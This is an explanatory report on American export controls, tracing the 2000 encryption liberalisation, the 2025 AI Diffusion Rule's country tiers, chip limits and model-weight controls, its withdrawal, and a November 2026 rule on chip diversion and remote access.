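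In July 2000 the White House announced that American firms could sell encryption of any strength to governments in the EU and eight other countries, and the Commerce Department wrote the change into its regulations that October. The eight were the ten countries on the EU's own list, minus the United States and Canada, which American exporters could already supply freely. The United States had drawn up its own list of trusted countries in 1998, but in 2000 it adopted one that its allies had written for their own trade.

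Most of the policy around that list is gone, but a supplement to Part 740 of the American regulations still names countries that get favourable treatment for encryption. It includes all the original countries, which were the 15 EU members in 2000 and eight others, and has grown mainly because the EU has. Private customers in most of the world can now get ordinary encryption products without an individual licence, so the list matters mostly for specialised equipment and for sales to governments. The Vienna thresholds of 56, 512 and 112 bits are also still in force, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length*. Nearly every modern product exceeds them, so they now mostly determine which products need paperwork.

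### Why the government gave way

There are four common explanations for the retreat, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Foreign competition certainly influenced the rules. The October 2000 change copied a European list within months, which is hard to explain any other way. But foreign products alone do not explain why the government gave way in September 1999. Trusted Information Systems had been counting them since 1993, and officials had acknowledged hundreds of them in 1997 without changing course. George Washington University later described its survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the export rules, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

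Lobbying fits the timing better. Americans for Computer Privacy began in March 1998 with more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association. The SAFE Act, a bill to relax the controls, gained 257 co-sponsors in the 435-member House of Representatives. Five committees had reported the bill by late July 1999, and the administration announced its new policy eight weeks later. Officials had reason to prefer a regulation to a law, because they could include the reviews and reports they wanted and change them later.

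The bill was still not certain to pass. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees had rewritten it to strengthen the president's power over exports, and a similar bill had died in the previous Congress. The threat of legislation probably mattered more than any particular bill.

The best-known court case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and that December she held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. When the Commerce Department took over the controls, she struck down its rules too. A federal appeals court upheld her decision in May 1999, and in June the Justice Department asked it to reconsider.

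Other judges had ruled for the government. It had refused to let Philip Karn export a diskette of source code that had already appeared in a book, and a court dismissed his case in 1996 because the law did not allow judges to review the president's decision to class something as a defence article. In July 1998 another judge rejected a free-speech challenge to the rules on internet publication. The government could therefore have kept fighting in court. Bernstein's case also concerned source code that people write and publish, so a final victory for him would not have let a bank buy a finished American product. The case probably helps explain why the January 2000 rule exempted public source code, although industry and privacy groups had also criticised an earlier draft for lacking that exemption.

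The last explanation is that police and intelligence agencies had found other ways to read messages. Governments were certainly paying for such methods. Five days after announcing the relaxation, Clinton sent Congress a bill that included $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. The French and German governments promised their agencies more technical capacity in the same statements that freed encryption. In Australia, a 1996 government-commissioned review had advised against key escrow and recommended letting the police hack into computers under warrant.

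This shows what governments offered their agencies as compensation, but not that the agencies were already content. The FBI's director had asked Congress in 1997 to require key recovery in products sold at home, and the Defense and Justice departments still opposed the relaxation bills in 1999. The NSA may have privately reached a different view, and the new rule was useful to it because officials would see strong products before they were sold abroad. But no public document shows that this is why the government changed its mind.

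Key recovery failed because US allies refused it. The scheme needed common rules, but by the end of 1998 the OECD had made it optional, Wassenaar had refused it special treatment and Canada had ruled out making it mandatory. William Daley, the commerce secretary, had already said in the spring of 1998 that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. The United States could maintain its export limits alone, so they lasted another year, until Congress, with industry support, seemed ready to remove them.

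## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS sorted every country into one of three groups for access to advanced AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published at 90 FR 4544 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the chips that train AI models and the weights of the strongest models. BIS had controlled AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), called the new controls and exceptions arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued.

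Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet its main security standards. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), so no one ever had to comply with the limits described here.

### Why officials wanted a worldwide rule

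BIS began its explanation of the rule with chemical and biological weapons, which also concern the Australia Group. It cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments from 2024 that AI could help people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on chemical or biological data might supply a procedure and then help the user work out why it failed. BIS also expected advanced models to help with cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance.

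Officials also wanted to influence where companies built the strongest models. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training them in the United States and closely allied countries. Training such a model takes many thousands of chips working together, so a government that controls the chips can influence where training happens.

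BIS chose a worldwide rule because buyers in China could get chips through other countries. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the earlier rules left exports to many destinations uncontrolled. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the further concern that cloud companies tend to build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and that some of those places may not reliably share American priorities.

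But the officials also wanted foreign customers to use American AI, and a simple ban would have defeated that aim. They therefore required a licence for every destination and wrote exceptions for the buyers they trusted.

### Three groups of countries

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Italy. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

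The bottom group consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Covington lists 23 of them: Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

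The other countries, about 150, were in the middle group. The table shows, for each group, what a company based and operating there could get.

| Group | Advanced AI chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Top | No individual licence | No individual licence, if stored securely |
| Middle | Licence, usually approved until the country reached its limit and then refused; small orders exempt | Licence, normally refused |
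| Arms-embargoed | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

BIS treated a company according to both its location and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany faced refusal, as its parent did. A Polish company's subsidiary there also could not use the top group's exception, but BIS would normally have approved its licence applications for chips.

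### The limits, counted in H100s

BIS set the chip limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Nvidia H100, a leading chip for training AI models when officials wrote the rule, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The table uses that figure to convert the rule's limits into H100 equivalents. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the rule's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

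| Allowance outside the top and arms-embargoed groups | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, under the low-volume exception | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country that gave Washington security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
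| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Because the rule limited total computing power, a country that bought faster chips could have bought fewer of them. AMD's MI300X has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, so the national limit would have allowed about 38,000 of them.

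The rule treated a model as highly advanced if its training took at least 10^26 operations. If chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach that threshold in roughly two months. A country's whole allowance would therefore have been enough to train such a model in 2025, if one developer had received all of it. A buyer with only the 1,700 chips of the low-volume exception would need nearly five years, so the exception was generous enough for a university or hospital but too small to train a leading model.

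The country limit was less strict than it appeared because it excluded chips delivered before 2025 and purchases under the low-volume exception. Thirty unrelated buyers that each used the full exception could import about 51,000 H100s in one year without using any of the country limit. BIS made the exception harder to abuse by counting all subsidiaries of one parent company as a single buyer and requiring each buyer to certify that it was within the exception's limit.

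### How a company could earn trust

A company could also get chips by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that BIS had vetted in advance. Once approved, it did not need a licence for each shipment, and its chips did not count against the host country's limit. BIS offered two forms of this status.

Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the top group. One approval would let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. But it could place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

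An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put 250,000 in middle-group countries, with up to 70,000 in any one of them. Those 70,000 were more than a middle-group country could license for itself in three years. A company with 100,000 could place only 7,000 in one country. The shares favoured companies that already had many chips at home. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) described the rule as arguably streamlining access for a small number of trusted American companies, and named Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

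National status was open to companies from both the top and middle groups. It covered one country at a time, up to the company limits in the table. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that each approved company had its own allowance, so several could operate in the same country. In 2027, one approved Polish company could have had over six times as many chips in Poland as the national limit allowed for all unapproved buyers combined.

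Both kinds of company had to accept close supervision. The main conditions were:

- no ties to the military or intelligence services of arms-embargoed countries, and disclosure of most investment from those countries
- no reliance on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from companies based there
- security controls equivalent to those for the American government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, checked each year by an accredited assessor
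- no windows in the main server areas, and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- vetting of staff who could enter the data centre unescorted
- a report twice a year on every advanced chip the company owned and where it was
- no training of models above the weights threshold outside the top group without BIS's permission

Applicants for national status also had to give BIS a list of customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. One method BIS suggested was to time signals between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a chip moved far away would take longer to reply. BIS could also wait for an agreement with the host government before approving an applicant, so a company with excellent security could still go without approval because of its location.

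### The control on model weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models, those whose weights the developer had not published, if their training had taken 10^26 or more operations. According to the National Law Review, this total included later training as well as the initial run, but not data collection and preparation.

BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's ability because developers can calculate it before they know what the model can do. The threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had used, according to Perkins Coie, so no existing model was covered. But a developer who finds a more efficient method can train a more capable model without reaching the threshold.

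The control did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a threshold. Officials would set this threshold by estimating how many operations it took to train a model as capable, on widely used benchmarks, as the most advanced open one. If the best open model matched closed models that had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

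This exemption addressed foreign availability, since there is little point in refusing a buyer a model when a comparable one is free to download. But it applied no matter who had published the free model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a strong enough open model.

The wording could also have controlled a closed model that was less powerful than the best open one. BIS's press release said such models were not controlled, but the regulation compared training operations, not the models themselves. Suppose a developer trained the most powerful open model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a rival used 2 × 10^26 to train a less powerful closed one. Read literally, the text still controlled the rival's model, because it had taken more operations than were needed to match the open one. Developers could ask BIS for a ruling in doubtful cases. Covington reports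 that the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would decide which open model was the most powerful.

If someone trained an open model further and kept the result private, BIS controlled the new version only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

Developers could still publish their newest model weights online for the whole world, including China, although they needed a licence to send them privately to a firm in Brazil. This followed the usual exemption for published information, which here covered the complete product.

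The rule required a licence to send controlled model weights to any country, with one exception. The exception applied if the recipient's ultimate parent was headquartered in the top group, the recipient was outside the arms-embargoed countries, and the weights were stored in a facility that met the security standards. BIS would normally refuse a licence for recipients from outside the top group.

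BIS let companies from the top group give permanent regular employees of any nationality access to model weights without a deemed export licence. A Chinese or Indian engineer could therefore continue working at an American developer, but the exemption did not cover a visiting researcher on a short contract.

The United States also claimed authority over model weights that foreigners trained on chips subject to American rules. If a French company trained a large enough model in France on H100s, it would need an American licence or exception to send the weights abroad. The claim extended to models that had been compressed or trained further. This use of the foreign direct product rules was far-reaching because few developers anywhere could train such a model without American chips or chips made with American tools.

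BIS also warned cloud companies to watch for customers from outside the top group who rented chips to train a model above the threshold. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad. If it did not ask and the customer exported them without a licence, the company risked being charged with helping to break the law.

### A British company hosting weights in Warsaw

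Suppose a British cloud company wants to run an American developer's closed model in Warsaw for customers in Poland. The model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its weights fill one terabyte. The company owns the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. Under the rule as written, the parties would have worked through the following questions.

1. **Does BIS control the weights?** Yes, if no published model is as good. If an open model caught up a year later, this control would fall away.
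2. **Is the recipient from the top group?** Yes, since its headquarters are in London. If its ultimate parent were an investment company in Singapore, BIS would presumably refuse.
3. **Is the data centre in an allowed place?** Yes. Poland is in the middle group, and the exception excluded only Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.
4. **Is the building secure enough?** It must have the annual security assessment, tamper protection, guards or alarms, and staff vetting described above. The weights must be on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data.
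5. **Could someone copy the weights out slowly?** The company must limit the output of every connection that leads to them. If a connection is fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, users may reach the model only through a narrow, well-tested interface. For one terabyte, that speed is about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 English words. A busy service would exceed it, so the company must build such an interface.
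6. **Can the company get the chips?** They need separate permission. With universal status, it could put 7 per cent of its fleet, or 14,000 H100s, in Poland. Otherwise it could import 1,700 a year under the low-volume exception or apply for a licence, in which case the chips would count towards Poland's limit.

If every answer is satisfactory, the developer can send the weights without a licence. Polish customers can then use the model through API access, which the rule did not restrict. BIS promised not to restrict this access at approved foreign data centres unless the government also restricted it at American ones. A Polish bank could also pay the British company to adapt the model, as long as the extra training took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training (5 × 10^25 here). The bank would need a licence to copy the adapted weights to its own servers, and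 BIS would normally refuse one.

A Polish cloud company next door would be treated differently, even with an identical building and better guards. With good security, it could receive hundreds of thousands of chips under national status, but BIS would still normally refuse it the weights because of where it was headquartered. Officials could count and inspect chips, but a company could copy the weights, so they were willing to trust companies from the middle group with the chips but not the weights.

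### Choosing the eighteen

According to Arnold & Porter, the top group consisted of places that had taken measures to prevent diversion of the chips and whose AI industries were unlikely to threaten American security. These criteria are sensible, but BIS published no country-by-country assessment that would let outsiders check how it applied them.

Membership of the export control regimes does not explain which countries were in the top group. Of the Australia Group's 42 member states, 24 were outside it, including Austria, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. American law let a laboratory send an anthrax culture to Warsaw without a chemical or biological licence, but a Polish company faced a national limit on AI chips. Chips carry a different risk, because a dishonest dealer can resell them in bulk for a profit. But Poland applies the same EU export control regulation as Germany, so any difference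 in the risk of diversion would have to come from how well each country enforces it. Poland was also on the list of friendly countries that Washington adopted for encryption in 2000.

Taiwan was placed in the top group without belonging to any of the four regimes. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are also important suppliers to the industry. Their role in chip production may have influenced officials, although it cannot explain why New Zealand and Spain were included.

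Other critics objected to limiting the middle group at all. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the limits would reduce demand for American-designed chips and encourage about 150 countries to build their computing systems on alternatives. *Silent Saboteurs*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, argued that some of the limits and ratios defied market logic and might soon be out of date. It also explained that BIS gained power over cloud companies by restricting everyone and then offering exemptions to companies that agreed to report where their chips were.

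The rule also had support within the industry. In *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic called it essential to competing with China and reducing chip smuggling, and asked the new administration to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic develops closed models and does not sell chips, so limits on chip sales would have cost it less than they would have cost Nvidia.

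The Brookings argument depends on how soon another supplier could offer comparable chips in large numbers, which nobody could have known in January 2025. The limits might also have had little immediate effect on a country that was not planning to buy anything like 50,000 H100s. But governments plan data centres years ahead, and BIS had declined to say what the national limits would be after 2027.

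### Protests from Europe

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, which excluded Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004 (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2025).

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and argued that it should be able to buy AI chips without limits. Virkkunen and Šefčovič had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped for a better outcome with the next one.

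The Baltic foreign ministers protested, warning of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*. Buyers in the top group had to sign a certificate that restricted trade in chips within the EU. A German company that bought chips under the exception, for example, had to promise not to pass them to a company in Lithuania without American permission, although goods normally move freely between the two countries. It also had to promise not to rent them to a Lithuanian company for training a model above the threshold.

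The rule also placed EU countries that shared projects in different tiers. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported concern that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

Poland objected most strongly. President Andrzej Duda said the country was in a "second basket", outside the group that the United States trusted most, according to a translation in Small Wars Journal. The Polish computing society PTI wrote in its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) that the decision was hard to understand because Poland was one of America's closest allies. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski asked the foreign minister to act at once, and the Polish embassy asked Washington for its reasons, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy to Gawkowski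 in the digital affairs ministry, later said the outgoing administration "was unable to provide us with a specific reason", according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*.

Polish experts and Poland's foreign minister disagreed about how much damage the rule would do. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* argued that in the long term 50,000 chips would not be enough for private companies in middle-group countries to create leading models, and that the rule would hinder large foreign companies from building data centres there. Industry experts quoted in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) warned that it could push countries towards Chinese suppliers. But after the Trump administration promised to drop the restrictions, the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called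 the affair "a storm in a teacup". He told an interviewer that Poland's two-year quota had been five times what it needed, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

Sikorski had reason to play down a dispute that had just ended in his favour. But if his figure was right, Poland immediately needed about 10,000 advanced chips and could have bought them under the limit. In that case, the complaints about trust were about Poland's ranking, not its supply of chips. Poland, a NATO member since 1999, had learned from an American regulation that Washington ranked it below Ireland, which has never joined the alliance.

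## From withdrawal to the November 2026 chip rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement but published neither until November 2026. In those eighteen months, the government mostly decided which foreign buyers to trust by making deals with them.

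Chip and cloud companies had lobbied hard against the rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out, and in February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the limits would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's objection is somewhat more credible because analysts had named it among the few companies the rule favoured. Governments outside the top group had complained too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came amid protests from industry and allies.

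The Commerce Department also argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland had made much the same complaint. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where he was about to offer chips on a scale that the rule would have made hard to license. No official gave this as a reason for the withdrawal, but the timing makes it a likely one.

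A regulation remains in place until another one removes it, so the Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations, unenforced. Companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts only restated older guidance. On the day of the announcement, BIS also warned that, under a catch-all control, exporters might need a licence to supply chips for training AI models if they knew the models were for weapons or military intelligence work in an arms-embargoed country.

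### Deals instead of tiers

The Gulf states were first. On 15 May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Under the Diffusion Rule, unapproved buyers in the UAE could together have received licences for about 50,000 H100s over three years.

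In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its national security rules, including protections against diversion, with American ones. Chip exports lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. BIS moved the UAE to its most favoured country list in July 2026.

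Deals let officials set conditions for a named buyer, which is more precise than a limit for a whole country. But other governments could not tell what would earn them the same terms. A published tier at least has criteria that outsiders can dispute, though BIS never explained how it applied them to Poland. The Gulf terms also mixed security promises with investment, and building a data centre in Texas does not prevent chips from being diverted from Abu Dhabi.

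The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is closer to a sales campaign than a trust tier. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. Officials choose which packages to promote and support them with diplomacy and federal finance. The customer has to buy American technology at every level. The order did not waive export controls, so a chosen package may still need a licence.

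The State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition with a published membership, in December 2025 to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Signatories pledge to reduce their dependence on risky suppliers and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not binding and does not exempt signatories from export licensing. BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk eleven months after the country signed.

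### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while the agency accepts comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the official term. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and BIS did not explain why it did.

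The rule addresses two problems. Smugglers were moving chips to China through other countries, and Chinese companies were renting chips that stayed outside China, which was usually legal.

To address smuggling, the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the seller files certain reports.

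To control renting, officials had to work around their own earlier opinions. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The new rule mostly keeps that position and controls the chips instead. Anyone who ships or transfers them needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

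"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. That many chips running for a year at 40 per cent of top speed would perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a highly advanced model. The limit is therefore low enough to stop projects much smaller than training a leading model. Data centres that share work as a single network count together, so an operator cannot rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese developer at each of two linked sites without a licence.

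The next table applies the two controls to new shipments of advanced chips, assuming that the seller knows who the customers will be.

| Who gets the chips, and where | Who uses them | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company in Poland | Polish customers | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian customers | No, but the seller must report |
| German company in Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes |
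| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian customers | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese developer renting 500 H100s | No |
| German company in Germany | Chinese online shop, for product recommendations | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for what BIS calls commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can train a language model overnight, so the exemption depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running.

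The control also applies after the chips are delivered, so if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year later, its owner or operator needs a licence. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign products does not apply. Data centres already providing such services had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of refusal that Chinese buyers of the chips themselves usually face. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

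A smaller change affects chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips they make are AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

The November 2026 chip rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement. It also removes entry 4E091, so the American control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. BIS never enforced that entry, so removing it doesn't change developers' obligations in practice. But the repeal covers every destination, including China. An American developer that wants to send a closed model's weights abroad now has to check only the remaining controls, such as embargoes, the Entity List, catch-all rules and any order about a particular model, like the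 one issued in June 2026.

### The diversion cases behind it

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company incorporated in Singapore. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the American account. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed.

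Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave the government's account in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police and customs had been investigating Megaspeed and other companies on their own initiative since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave Huang a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, and Huang was barred from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six people besides Huang continues.

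Nobody has published an official figure for the chips involved. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips worth more than $4.8 billion over two years, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. At a rough price of $40,000 per chip, including some of the cost of the rest of the server, $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 chips, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's three-year limit for a middle-group country. These are total purchases, and the share that reached China, if any, is unknown. Megaspeed says it takes its export control obligations seriously and has hired an American law firm to fully inventory its chips.

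Investigators in both countries have brought charges in other cases:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation. The Ministry of Home Affairs counted four people and four companies charged by July 2026, mostly over server purchases.
- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
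- On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, as the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) reports.
- On 13 November Singapore charged a fifth person and two more companies (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026)). The case involves 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips to a server, the usual number, that would be about 7,300 chips.

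The American departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on purchases by institutions that American companies may not supply without a licence, which suggests that middlemen were involved.

Megaspeed became a political scandal on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid press reports that he had a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive. Neither government has confirmed reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. BIS filed the rule four days later. Because the rule is 132 pages long and lawyers had long expected one, the scandal probably determined its timing but little of its content.

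The timing of the other measures is harder to defend. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to the company for 17 months. Blacklisting Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 would have bound every other supplier too and required no new regulation.

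### How the five governments responded

Singapore defended its reputation and legal position. A government spokesperson said that the country did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Two ministries said that they were studying the rule (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). A week later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the Megaspeed investigation would continue (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

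Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Its prosecutors have instead charged people with lying to server suppliers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. These charges protect American rules only indirectly, because a buyer who told the supplier where the servers were going would not have committed the fraud, though an honest supplier would then have refused the sale.

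The Ministry of Home Affairs also complained about American cooperation. Its police had sought information about the American server maker Supermicro, which they said had cooperated only to a limited extent. They had asked American authorities for help since July 2025 and received little. The government had reason to publish this because it faced the threat of lower status for tolerating evasion, but the complaint is specific enough to check.

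By the time the rule came out, Malaysian police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub for AI chips (The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026)). Malaysia had also required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025. On 13 November the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's local subsidiary, had re-exported chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)).

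Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November that they should comply with the new rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, so Malaysia had much to lose. Johari also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

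On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but none that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the condition as allowing American companies to export chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule mainly covers chips going into Malaysia, so Anwar may have been describing separate trade talks.

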